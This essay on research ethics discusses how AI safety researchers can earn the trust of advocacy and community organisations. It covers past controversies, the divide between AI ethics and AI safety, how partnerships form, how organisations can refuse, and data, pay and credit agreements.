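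The closures probably hurt people at risk of HIV as well. The West African trial ran in Ghana, Cameroon and Nigeria, and two of its three sites stopped early. The Nigerian site stopped because the trial's sponsor judged that it could not meet the required standards. *Tenofovir Disoproxil Fumarate for Prevention of HIV Infection in Women* reports eight infections among 936 participants, two in women assigned to tenofovir and six in women assigned to a placebo, which were too few to show whether the drug worked. *Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis for the Prevention of HIV Infection in High Risk Populations* later found that five of seven trials of tenofovir-based drugs had shown protection, which neither the protesters nor the researchers could have known in 2004.

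### Spectrum 10K

Spectrum 10K, a £3 million study led by the Autism Research Centre at the University of Cambridge, aimed to collect DNA and health information from 10,000 autistic people and their families. It opened on 24 August 2021 and paused on 10 September.

According to The Transmitter's *Backlash from autistic community pauses research, exposes communication gaps*, the chief objection was that participants had to let outside bodies use their genetic data without knowing everything those bodies might do with it. Critics feared that somebody would develop a prenatal test and that fewer autistic people would be born. Many also distrusted the study's leader, Simon Baron-Cohen. Scientific American's *High-Profile Autism Genetics Project Paused Amid Backlash* quotes a psychologist who thinks Baron-Cohen's theories stigmatise autistic people by suggesting they lack empathy. More than 5,000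 people signed a petition against the study. The charity Autistica asked the team to remove its endorsement, and the National Autistic Society's *Spectrum 10K* (2025) says the society had declined to take part.

The researchers had consulted an advisory group of about a dozen autistic people and relatives. Baron-Cohen later said that this was standard practice at the time and not nearly enough. In *Update on Spectrum 10K*, Baron-Cohen (2021) apologised for being unclear about the study's aims and promised not to analyse the data already collected. Research ethics committees had approved the project, but this did not satisfy enough of the people whose DNA it needed. Britain's Health Research Authority reviewed the project after complaints and concluded in May 2022 that the English committee's approval still stood, as The Transmitter reported.

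An independent agency and an autistic researcher then consulted more than 500 people. The team considered making DNA samples optional, letting autistic people decide who could use the data, and admitting people without a formal diagnosis. In January 2025 it closed the study instead. The Autism Research Centre's *Spectrum 10K* (2025) gives as the reason that other large genetic databases had become available. This may well be true, but those databases overtook the study during a pause of more than three years that the opposition had caused.

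In the Autism Research Centre's *What the Spectrum 10K Consultation Taught Us*, Baron-Cohen describes much of the dispute as a misunderstanding of his team's intentions. He says that meeting the researchers reduced some people's mistrust. But the objection to data sharing did not depend on his intentions. The study's funder, like many others, required researchers to share their results, and even a sincere team cannot promise how others will use shared data. Control over access, which the abandoned redesign included, would have met that objection better than a friendlier relationship.

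The critics did not speak for everyone either. *What do parents of nonverbal and minimally verbal autistic children think* (Asbury, Toseeb and Barrow, 2024) reports the views of 20 parents, who supported some genetic research if it was ethical, open and meant to help autistic people. *Exploring community perspectives on autism genetics research* (De Wit, Zinkstok and colleagues, 2025) presents a survey of over 1,700 autistic adults in the Netherlands, along with parents and guardians. About 67% of respondents wanted to learn more about how autism is inherited. They could want this without being willing to give their DNA, so the survey does not show that Spectrum 10K would have been popular. It does suggest that a researcher who hears only from a boycott campaign, or only from a friendly advisory panel, will misjudge the community.

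### Harm from systems already in use

People who have never taken part in a study may still have encountered an AI system built without them in mind. In January 2020, Detroit police accused Robert Williams, a Black man, of stealing watches and arrested him in front of his wife and two young daughters. Face recognition software had matched his old driving licence photograph to a poor image from a shop's camera. He spent about 30 hours in custody for a theft he did not commit. The city settled his lawsuit in 2024 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based only on such a match.

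Researchers had already published reasons for caution. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru pointed to a cause that could also affect face matching. Developers tested their systems mostly on lighter-skinned faces, so a program could score well and still fail on darker-skinned people.

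From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to select childcare benefit applications that might be fraudulent or mistaken. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the applications with high scores without being able to see the reasons for the scores. They wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many to repay tens of thousands of euros. The harm fell mainly on families with an immigrant background. Harsh rules and the officials who applied them caused most of it, but the model's scores affected which families faced them. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality discriminatory in 2020, and the government resigned over the wider scandal in January 2021.

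AI safety researchers did not build either system, but the people harmed often cannot tell them apart from the people who did. Safety researchers may work for a company that sells AI systems, or have trained in the same university departments as the people who build them. If they ask a group like the Dutch parents for help with a test, the parents may reasonably wonder who will see their answers and whether the state could use them, and may also ask what safety researchers were doing in 2013.

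### Who works in AI safety

Some distrust concerns the AI safety field itself. In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton University began to study how the field had grown, reading its founding texts and tracing which research, fellowships and community-building its funders supported. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that several overlapping groups had merged into one community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. Many members came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, or from longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future.

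"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" opens with an imaginary but typical recruit, a computer science student at an American university who joins a student group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online forums and takes a job building language models. The community is sustained by forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Nobody on this route has to meet a union or a patients' group. A lot of the community's money has come from a few wealthy donors. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried funded many projects through his FTX Future Fund, which dissolved after his exchange went bankrupt.

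In *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) fear that these ideas could crowd out others and make well-documented problems, such as discriminatory hiring software, seem less urgent. They also acknowledge that a growing number of people join the field without any attachment to effective altruism, though these newcomers still pass through institutions it shaped. Their description of the field as looking "hundreds of years" ahead is out of date at best, since many safety researchers expect dangerous systems within years. The paper explains why an outsider might distrust the field, but it does not measure how many outsiders do.

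One reply from people in the field is that it is less uniform than it looks. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Many thought that the main threat was a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, but the interviewer found more opposition to this view than expected. Some interviewees listed insularity among the field's own mistakes. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) go further and defend a broad definition of AI safety that would include discrimination, though adopting this definition would not in itself change where money and staff go.

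Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a code to make the field's claims easier to check. In a small pilot, with himself as the only coder, he reviewed ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making capable systems behave acceptably. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. Navaie wants research records that affected communities, among others, can inspect and contest. That is close to what O'Neill asks of trustworthy institutions, but the code has eight principles and a scoring system, and a support group would probably need help to use it.

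### The divide from AI ethics

Researchers who study discrimination, surveillance and working conditions usually call their field AI ethics. Many of them argue that AI safety diverts attention and funding from harms that marginalised people already suffer. Some engineers respond that ethics researchers demand justice without saying what a developer should change. This dispute matters for trust because an advocacy organisation that works on present harms has probably met ethics researchers first, and may have heard about AI safety from them.

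*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 ethics papers from two conferences with 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored nearly all of them from 1 to 4 on how directly they engaged with the other field and on how far they combined the two fields' ideas. Both scores were low for 95.4% of the scored papers, which the researchers call disengagement. Of the other 163 papers, 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side, 59 tried to connect them critically, and 32 attacked the other side. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other side.

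The headline figure makes the divide look more hostile than it is. The researchers define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores only measure whether a paper discusses the other field, and someone writing about noisy data may have no reason to do so. The scoring was also difficult, and the researchers' scores at first agreed only modestly with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores.

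Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that participatory methods appeared in the ethics papers but were almost entirely absent from the safety papers. A community that wants a say in research therefore has better reason to expect one from ethics researchers. The results do not show whether ethics and safety researchers distrust each other, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately left relations between the two groups for sociologists and anthropologists to study.

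In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by keyword, then mapped collaborations among the 4,564 researchers who had written at least two of them. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Safety researchers could be linked to ethics researchers through five or fewer co-author steps in 16.9% of possible pairs, compared with the 21.5% expected if the field labels were random.

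They also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields, and they conclude that contact depends on a few people. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network and would exist without any divide. In their data, 51% of authors had used keywords from both fields. The separation is real, but more researchers cross it than the main figure suggests. An advocacy organisation could therefore ask an ethics researcher it already knows to introduce it to a safety researcher.

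### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Relations between safety groups and advocacy organisations have eased most in politics. From 26 to 28 January 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, hosted about 90 political, religious and community leaders in New Orleans. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives and progressive organisers. None of them knew who else would be there until they walked in, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), a report from The Verge reposted by the Institute for Family Studies.

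The institute deliberately left out the AI industry. Technology executives had attended its 2017 conference at Asilomar in California. Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears* reports that Emilia Javorsky, one of the institute's directors, believed corporate influence had dominated earlier discussions. Leaving the industry out probably made it easier for unions to attend, but it also kept out the many safety researchers who work for AI companies, including those with the most access to the models.

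The institute published the resulting *Pro-Human AI Declaration* on 4 March 2026. According to i-SCOOP's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the declaration's five sections call for keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power, protecting human experience, preserving human agency and liberty, and holding AI companies responsible. The signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies, and campaign groups such as Pause AI, which worry mainly about catastrophe. A few years earlier, many people would have expected the teachers and Pause AI to be on opposite sides of the argument about present and future harms.

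The leaders showed some trust in the institute by coming to a meeting without a guest list. But a union can sign a declaration without depending on a researcher's competence or goodwill. Signing does not require the union to hand over transcripts or introduce researchers to its members, and the union can campaign for audits of AI companies while thinking that safety researchers would conduct them badly. The signatories also had a common opponent, which can hold a coalition together without giving its members much reason to rely on one another. The people at the meeting were leaders, and a teacher whose union signed may never have heard of the declaration. She would still have to decide whether to tell a stranger what a chatbot had said to one of her pupils.

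The earlier disputes suggest that sharing a community's aims is not enough to earn its trust. Act Up–Paris supported tenofovir trials in general but protested against the ones in Cambodia and Cameroon. The National Autistic Society wanted more autism research but would not join Spectrum 10K. Both organisations objected to how a particular team proposed to treat the people it was studying.

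## Starting a partnership and choosing the problem

A research team decides much of how it will treat people before it collects any data, when it chooses whom to approach, what to offer them and what to study. Most evidence about this stage comes from projects that use AI for social benefit, such as to predict crop prices or plan patrols against poachers. Researchers on these projects usually want to build something useful, whereas safety researchers look for harm, but both approach the same kinds of organisation. Two interview studies cover such partnerships from opposite sides.

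### What community organisations reported

For *Come to us first*, Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people from charities, international bodies and government services about 14 AI projects. They emailed 50 organisations whose projects they had found online, and 14 replied. Most interviewees had worked with university teams, and the rest with companies, volunteers or short fellowship programmes.

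Only two of the 14 projects reached real use. One was a chatbot that answers farmers' questions, and the other helped government agencies detect misinformation during elections. Some projects were still running, so the number may have risen since. But the search favoured well-publicised projects, which probably had more money and better results than most.

Funders often chose the problem. One organisation sent a technology company several ideas for a grant, and the company picked one that was not the organisation's priority. The grant provided three months of help from a student team, which led to a publication, but the organisation never used the resulting model. Another interviewee described building a data platform full of features a donor wanted to see, and warned that such a platform fails in the field because nobody else wants it.

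The organisations did a lot of the work. Their staff obtained ethical approval for health data, cleaned datasets, and persuaded people who were wary of scams to give their phone numbers to a health information service for mothers. When a student team reported accuracy above 90%, one employee suspected that the model had fitted its training data too closely to work on new cases. Technical teams nevertheless tended to judge projects by accuracy and publications. An organisation that works on Indigenous languages cared about how many people in the community used its model, but the project produced papers instead.

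Interviewees wanted researchers to come to them before choosing a problem, share leadership of the project, and train their organisations' staff. Lin and colleagues note that both successful projects met all three wishes. This is weak evidence, since only two projects succeeded. Interviewees had started seven of the 14 projects on their organisations' behalf, and five of those seven had not been put to use. The election project was also closer to a purchase than a partnership, because the organisation hired a software company to keep control.

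### What researchers reported

Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 researchers between March and August 2025 for *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*. Most of the interviewees were academics, and 21 were in the United States. The paper covers 38 projects, including five of the team's own, and lists 23 as deployed.

That is a far higher share than two in 14, partly because they sought out experienced researchers who had published on their projects. The two sides may also count differently. One researcher remarked that a deployment may last just long enough to write a paper. For *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) interviewed five researchers on participatory projects, and three said partners were no longer using their algorithms after the handover.

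Researchers knew that partners doubted their motives. One described the usual fear as "you just come and get a paper, and then you're gone". Schools and local governments were especially cautious because earlier work with academics had sometimes led to information leaks and bad press.

Publishing incentives make this suspicion partly fair. A doctoral student in machine learning may see classmates publish three papers a year while she spends months on engineering that no journal or conference will reward. One researcher got fieldwork through peer review by presenting it as an application in a methods paper, and added technical improvements of little use. One of Majumdar's co-authors admits to including trivial theorems for the same reason.

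Someone at the partner organisation usually does the work unpaid, on top of an existing job. One of the team's collaborations relied on volunteers in a time zone 12 hours away, which slowed it so much that several projects became unsustainable. A charity's volunteers also move on after researchers have trained them, and students graduate with nobody to take over their code.

### What carries over to safety research

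The deployment figures are a poor guide to how often safety partnerships succeed. A charity that helps researchers test a chatbot wants the company to change the chatbot or a regulator to step in, rather than something to install. A university team can promise neither, so a study that the researchers consider a complete success could still disappoint the charity.

The same pressures apply in safety partnerships. Safety researchers also need papers, charity staff still have other jobs, and both sides lose people. Suspicion may be worse, since some safety researchers work for the company whose product did the harm. Partners in social-benefit projects commonly object that they do not need AI. People whom an existing system harms cannot decline it in this way, and are more likely to object that the researchers are testing for the wrong harm.

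### Finding the organisation

Kim and colleagues also reviewed 37 AI projects that involved the public. Researchers usually made the first contact, and most of them recruited through organisations. All five interviewees relied heavily on people they already knew, because approaching strangers had mixed results. One interviewee's colleague had emailed dozens of local non-profits without starting any collaborations. Organisations that don't reply may just be busy, but they may also distrust the researcher's university.

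An interviewee at a non-profit said that a stranger's offer of money can look like odd market research. The interviewees advised showing examples of earlier work, stating the payment clearly, and explaining what the organisation in particular could contribute. A director of advocacy or programmes is a promising first contact, since having such a post suggests that the organisation has time to collaborate.

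Relying on acquaintances also narrows the range of views a team hears. The same interviewee often made cold calls anyway, because staying with existing contacts meant "talking to the same people with the same interests". A safety team that always asks the one digital rights group it knows will hear a lot about privacy, but perhaps little about what happens to people who have never heard of the group.

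Researchers with no contacts can begin with a conversation. *Bridging Research and Practice Through Conversation* (Russo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a group of quantitative researchers who spoke to more than 20 practitioners, including a lawyer, a doctor and several social workers, over three years. Each member invited one person a year. The conversations had no research question and no expectation of working together later. Afterwards, the interviewer wrote a blog post over which the practitioner had editorial control.

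Members found it daunting to approach practitioners for the first time. They worried about accidentally using demeaning language, and found that reading about the practitioner's work beforehand helped. They came away with a more realistic idea of how long a useful project would take. It is less clear whether the practitioners, who each gave up about an hour, gained anything, because the paper reports only the researchers' reflections.

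Before approaching a community, a team should learn about its history with research. The University of Oxford's *Initiating interactions and building trust* (2023) suggests finding out how people have taken part in research before and whether they valued it. It also recommends reading what the community has published about itself, such as manifestos, blogs and glossaries of preferred terms. An hour of this reading could keep the team from starting the first meeting with a term the community considers insulting.

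### Introductions through an intermediary

Researchers who are new to a community can also ask someone it already trusts to introduce them. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) draws on interviews with 18 people who organise public involvement in machine learning projects. The interviewees relied heavily on existing relationships, and one called it crucial to cultivate a trusted partner who could bring people together.

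Sometimes the intermediary does nearly all the work with the community. In one project on HIV prevention among homeless young people, computer scientists wrote an algorithm that chose which young people to train as peer leaders. A team of social work researchers had a long partnership with the drop-in centres they used. The team recruited the young people, used space at the centres, and ran the programme with its own funding.

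In other cases the advocacy organisation should make the first contact. A researcher quoted by the University of Oxford did not feel comfortable approaching a very marginalised group directly, so an advocacy group held the first meetings and distributed flyers through local services. Katrina Messiha, a public health researcher who wrote in 2026 about British workshops on dementia risk, recommends working with trusted organisations before fixing the study's protocol. An organisation that joins later can help with recruitment but has little chance to change the research questions.

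In these arrangements, as with the Human Line Project, the community places most of its trust in the intermediary. Two of Kim's interviewees belonged to teams that had split into a community group and a technical group, so the people writing the algorithm had little to do with decisions about the community. This can work well, but the technical researchers may never hear a passing remark that would have changed their model. The intermediary also takes a risk, because people who feel misled will blame whoever introduced them to the researchers.

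A partnership also needs support inside the organisation. Several of Majumdar's interviewees looked for an internal champion, an employee who understands the project and argues for it among colleagues. One team found this easiest when the champion knew some economics or probability. Someone with the power to approve the work must also agree to it. One researcher waited a year and a half for a hospital contact who had stopped answering emails, then found a partner at another hospital and applied for a grant within three months.

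An enthusiastic leader may not be enough to sustain a project. One of Kim's interviewees described a project that collapsed just before deployment, even though the charity's chief executive had been very keen at the start. The interviewee thought inviting the charity to more meetings, including technical ones, might have helped. More than one person at the charity would then also have known the project, which matters when its main supporter changes jobs.

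### Useful work before any request

The clearest example of earning access comes from a study of harm from AI at work. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed cancer specialists for a year as their hospital system adopted AI software that plans radiation treatment. The specialists had little time, and payment did not tempt them. Many thought AI was coming to sideline or replace them, and they saw the researchers as its representatives.

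The team spent months consulting on AI projects without expecting anything in return. It also included practising clinicians, who vouched for the work and guided recruitment. Eventually 42 people took part: 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, 7 dosimetrists (who design the treatment plans) and 8 administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which they watched people work and explain their thinking aloud.

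The software made planning 15% faster, so it was a success by the hospital's own measures. But in the observations, dosimetrists who used to draft three or four plans by hand often stopped at one or two once they had seen the software's suggestion. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists admitted that they had become slower and less proficient at planning without the software. In one workshop, participants described near misses that they had not previously connected with fading skills.

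Professionals do not readily tell outsiders that they are getting worse at treating cancer, so trust probably made a difference, though protections for participants may also have helped. The researchers used pseudonyms, and managers could not see the logs in which clinicians recorded their reasons for decisions. When some participants feared that colleagues would recognise their handwriting in workshop drawings, the group voted to have an artist redraw them. Ehsan and colleagues did not compare their team with one that skipped the consulting, and the clinicians on the team might have gained the same access without it. Most of the evidence of lost skill is also self-reported.

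Few teams could copy this approach in full. It takes months of free consulting, and a doctoral student may not have that much time. The specialists also had a use for advice about AI, which a tenants' association might not. Majumdar's interviewees most often recommended something quicker, a "quick win" such as a simple analysis that answers a question the partner already has. Within the first three months, one researcher gives partners a chart or an interface they can understand. A member of Russo's group said that most people need only Excel, not machine learning.

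One quick way to help the eating disorder charity might be to tally the chatbots its helpline callers mention and their complaints about them. The charity could use this in its campaigns even if no study followed. Early help can also create pressure, since staff who have accepted months of free work may find it awkward to refuse a request for transcripts. Researchers should therefore make clear at the start that they will help even if the charity refuses such requests.

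### Agreeing on the problem

A researcher in Majumdar's study visited a wildlife conservation organisation to discuss AI that would help protect animals from poachers. A senior official thought the idea was awesome, but the rangers were completely opposed. They said they needed better shoes and guns, because the poachers had newer ones.

The rangers' complaint was that the project addressed the wrong need, not that the software would fail. Such software can work, and Majumdar's list includes a deployed system for planning anti-poaching patrols that the same researcher worked on. But a patrol plan is of limited use to a ranger who has worn-out shoes and may meet a better-armed gang. Because the researchers had come to talk about AI, the conversation started with a solution, and the official had no reason to mention the rangers' shoes.

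A safety team can make a similar mistake. It might plan to test whether a chatbot gives users instructions for self-harm, because other papers have measured this and the results would be easy to compare. The charity might be much more worried about a calorie-counting app that congratulates users for skipping meals. If they compromise on a problem that is easy to study but not central to the charity's work, the charity has little reason to give it staff time. One of Majumdar's interviewees had seen partners lose interest in this way.

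Showing people a working model early can help, since many find AI hard to discuss in the abstract. But *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* relays a warning that using machine learning to explore a problem may rule out the option of not using it. It seems better to ask people about their difficulties first and show them the model later.

Shared leadership would mean that either side can propose or reject a problem. The organisation knows which harms its members face most often, and the researchers know which of those they can measure with the data and time available. They should check early that the data exists. One team took about half a year to learn that its partner had never collected the data the project needed.

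Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Abolition?*, tried an open agenda with people who had good reason to distrust AI. They interviewed nine practitioners of restorative and transformative justice, which deal with wrongdoing by repairing harm instead of punishing people. They then asked six of the nine to correct the findings and to imagine technology that might help with a conflict. The team used this work to draw up criteria for judging language models. One criterion, which few developers would think to test, is whether a model recognises when involving the courts or a university office would make matters worse.

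The project still aimed to deploy a system built on a language model, so others had chosen the kind of tool the practitioners were shaping. The paper also describes work in progress, and the project had not yet compared the models.

Giving partners control early can persuade them to continue. One of Majumdar's interviewees built an elaborate interface because a partner wanted to adjust the system's settings. The partner hardly needed the interface once it trusted the results, but the researcher believed the partner would never have deployed the system without one. In a safety study, a partner charity might have the right to add test questions or pause the work. Such rights belong in a written agreement, along with payment and data terms.

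### Whom the organisation speaks for

The official and the rangers were on the same side of the partnership but wanted different things. At the hospital, one administrator asked what the problem was if everything looked good, while some clinicians felt their judgement was getting worse. Someone who had spoken only to managers would have reported success in both places.

Officials can also define a community so that it leaves out the people most at risk. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a model to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The county cited six project meetings as evidence that it had engaged the community, but according to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), "community" in the official account meant service providers. No official document mentions what affected families told researchers in a separate study, even to say that the county considered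 and rejected it.

Some communities have rival organisations. In the United States, the Autistic Self Advocacy Network is run by autistic people. It has long criticised Autism Speaks, a larger charity founded by the grandparents of an autistic boy, for treating autism as a disease and giving autistic people too little say. The National Council on Severe Autism, led mostly by parents, argues that self-advocates do not represent people who need constant care. If a chatbot coached an autistic teenager to make eye contact and hide repetitive movements, a parents' group might welcome the coaching as useful training, while a self-advocacy group might classify it as harm.

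The dispute over Spectrum 10K divided autistic people and families in a similar way. Researchers cannot settle such disputes and should not try. They can include both groups, report where the groups disagree, and avoid a single "harmful" label for behaviour that the groups judge differently. This makes the results of a safety test less clear, and a company may then choose whichever group's judgement suits it.

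Intermediaries become gatekeepers when nobody can reach a community without them. One of Majumdar's interviewees pointed out that newcomers without connections may be shut out. A gatekeeper can have good reasons for turning researchers away, such as protecting members who are exhausted by repeated surveys. It can also steer researchers away from members who criticise its leaders, probably without the researchers ever finding out.

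Many affected people belong to no organisation. Messiha suggests meeting people where they already feel safe, such as at community cafés and shared meals, and letting them drop in, because a person in insecure housing may not be able to keep appointments. Reaching these people takes time. One of Kim's interviewees left out a group because ethics approval and other obstacles might have added years to the project. The interviewee later regretted this, thinking that even a small, biased sample would have been better than none.

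A researcher can check some of this before committing to a partner:

- Ask how the organisation chooses its leaders, who funds it, and when it last asked members about the harm in question.
- Talk to front-line staff and ordinary members without the director in the room.
- Ask who disagrees with the organisation, and speak to at least one of those critics. Russo and colleagues found that practitioners in one field may hold opposing views.
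- Compare the people it introduces with those most exposed to the harm, for example by age, language or severity of illness.
- Keep a public way to take part, as the Stanford team did in its study of chatbot delusions.
- Publish who took part and who did not, with the reasons. Kim and colleagues found that many projects leave this out.

No organisation will pass every check. A small charity with an unelected founder may still know more about a harm than anyone else, and can be a good partner as long as the paper does not present the charity's view as that of everyone affected.

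### Deciding whether to proceed

By this point both sides should know enough to decide whether to stop. One of Majumdar's interviewees advised asking hard questions early, including whether the partner is serious and what success would require. The researchers need to know that the organisation has staff time to spare, and that taking part will not burden people who are already overstretched. The organisation needs to know how long the funding lasts, who will take over if the student graduates, and whether the researchers will publish a result it dislikes.

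A partnership can also go ahead in a reduced form. One of Kim's interviewees worked with a non-profit centre that decided not to use the project's main product, an algorithm, in its daily work. The centre still benefited from the research, which had helped with administrative tasks and services for its community. The senior researcher had a long-standing relationship with a collaborator who knew the field, which may be why the centre could turn down the algorithm without a falling-out.

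### When a community refuses

AI developers usually use "refusal" to mean a chatbot declining a request. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) distinguishes this from refusal as an act of resistance by marginalised communities. In the second sense, a community may decide that a system or study should not exist, however well designed.

One of Lin's interviewees, who managed data science at an international organisation working with refugees, was tired of companies that wanted to try their products on refugees. The interviewee's answer was "don't contact me until I contact you", and the interviewee added that refugees are human beings, not guinea pigs. Here a staff member refused on behalf of people who may not have known about the offer.

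Organisers can also make refusal impossible by never asking whether a tool should be used at all. In Allegheny County, meetings covered whether the tool would collect or share new data about families. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* argues that the process had filtered out objections to the tool's basic premise before participation began, such as the objection that signs of poverty should not count as signs of danger to a child. People could comment on the tool's details but had no recognised way to say that the county should not have it.

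People also need information in order to refuse sensibly. *Towards Designing for Resilience* (2026), a study of an AI business-planning tool at a small business centre, calls for "informed refusal", in which designers make the stakes clear enough for a community to judge whether a tool fits its needs. Nobody knows how often refusal succeeds. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) examines why organisations abandon AI systems or never build them, and notes that cases where outside involvement was decisive are hard to identify because people rarely publish on systems that never appeared.

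Supporters of binding refusal argue that participation means little without it, because an organisation can adopt the suggestions it likes and keep control of the agenda. Mushkani concludes that preventing this takes explicit rights to audit, refuse and revise. The community also bears most of the risk if the project goes wrong. There is a further reason in safety research, where a union might decline to help test hiring software because a good result would help the vendor sell it. If the researchers could then recruit some of the union's members and carry on, its objection would have achieved nothing.

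The main argument against a veto is that no organisation can refuse research on behalf of everyone it affects. The protests against the tenofovir trials helped to end research that might have protected other people at risk of HIV, and some parents of autistic children wanted genetic research that activists opposed. A veto could also shield a company, since a patients' group that received money from the maker of a medical chatbot could block an audit that its own members needed. One interviewee in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* objected more broadly that innovation is not a matter of building consensus, though this objection is weaker for safety research, which is supposed to slow a product down when it finds something wrong.

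How binding a refusal should be depends on what the community is refusing. An organisation's decision to withhold its records, its name or its help with recruitment should be final, and so should an individual's decision not to take part. But an organisation should not be able to stop a member from volunteering, or researchers from testing a public chatbot with invented users. If it objects to either, the team should still hear the objection, change the study where it can, and publish the objection alongside the results.

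The case for a community veto is strongest when someone plans to use a system on people who cannot avoid it, such as families under investigation. Researchers usually cannot grant that veto, because a company or a government decides whether to use the system. Researchers can refuse to build or test it, and before the community agrees to anything, they can explain that this is the only refusal they can guarantee.

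## Agreements on data, pay and credit

Once a research team and an advocacy organisation decide to go ahead, they should write down what each has promised. This is useful even for partners who get on well, because the student who made the promises will graduate, the charity's director may change jobs, and their successors will have only the document. A good agreement also reduces how much trust a project needs. For example, if a charity never hands over its members' names, the members don't have to rely on the researchers to keep those names private.

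Advocates' complaints about past projects are a useful guide to what agreements should include. In May 2023 the Computing Community Consortium, an American body that helps computer scientists plan research, held a workshop for 53 people. About half were computing researchers, and the rest were advocates or members of communities that AI systems affect. *Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society CCC Workshop Report* (Venkatasubramanian, Gebru and colleagues, 2024) describes their complaints. Researchers had named one participant's organisation as a collaborator in a grant proposal without ever contacting it. Another participant spent many unpaid hours reviewing a paper about sex workers and explaining how it could harm them. The paper was published with none of the suggested changes, and the reviewer had no way to object. Some participants felt unable to leave a project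 once it had started.

The workshop's norms for researchers respond to these complaints:

- Listen first, and remember that you are an outsider.
- Ask for consent early and often, and protect partners' confidentiality.
- Expect no free labour, and let community members lead.
- Make the project's goals and each side's role clear from the start.
- Give the community access to the finished research.
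- Agree in advance how to repair any harm.

The discussions were confidential, so nobody can check the individual stories. The norms are the participants' advice, not the result of a trial, and they are too general to settle a dispute, so partners need specific clauses.

### The clauses

Suppose the eating disorder charity from earlier examples agrees to share its members' chatbot transcripts with a university team. The agreement might contain these terms.

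| Clause | Possible terms | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The team tests whether the chatbot encourages users to starve themselves | Researchers use a vague form to study something else, as happened to the Havasupai |
| Who holds the data | The charity keeps the originals and lends the team copies | The charity has to ask the university for its own members' records |
| Who removes identifiers | A charity employee removes them before the transfer, and a second person checks | Each side assumes that the other has done it |
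| Later uses | The team may repeat the test on new chatbots, but needs permission for anything else | The transcripts end up training a commercial product |
| Withdrawal | Members may withdraw without giving a reason until a stated date | A member learns too late that the team cannot undo her contribution |
| Security | The team encrypts the files, names everyone with access and reports any breach within a day | A shared password or stolen laptop exposes members |
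| Review before publication | The charity has 30 days to correct errors and point out identifying details | Members recognise themselves in print |
| Authorship | Both sides decide at the start who will be an author, who will get thanks and who will stay anonymous | The charity's work goes uncredited, or the credit reveals someone's illness |
| End of the project | The team deletes its copies, reports to members and names someone to answer later questions | The transcripts stay on a former student's computer |

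Partners should settle ownership by agreement rather than rely on the law's default rules. A speaker in the Centre on Knowledge Governance's *The NOODL license* points out that whoever records a person speaking generally owns the copyright in the recording. A university that records a community's elders could therefore own the copyright unless a contract assigns it to someone else.

If the charity removes identifiers before sharing the data, as the Human Line Project did, the researchers never see the names. But a small charity may not know which details, when combined, could identify someone. A researcher would probably remove identifiers more thoroughly, but would have to see everything first.

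Review before publication needs a limit, because a charity that can block a paper can suppress results it dislikes. It seems fairer to let the charity correct facts, remove identifying details and publish any disagreement alongside the findings. This gives the sex workers' reviewer some recourse without giving anyone a veto over the conclusions. The partners should also name someone outside both organisations who can pause the work if either side breaks the terms.

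Credit is easiest to arrange before the work starts. *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, from the Kenyan research centre CIPIT, describes a "split sheet" that the centre helped to develop. People who build an African dataset use the sheet to record what each contributes and agree on percentages. However, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues warn that authorship may be worthless to a community partner, or even harmful.

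### Consent when data trains a model

The withdrawal and deletion clauses work well until someone trains a model on the transcripts. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, a little at a time over many examples. This spreads each transcript's influence across a great many weights, and deleting the file afterwards does not change them.

The sure way to remove that influence is to retrain the model without the transcript, which can cost millions of dollars for a large model. Cheaper methods are meant to remove the effect of particular material from a trained model, but it is difficult to prove that nothing remains. Models also sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, so a stranger could see part of a private conversation.

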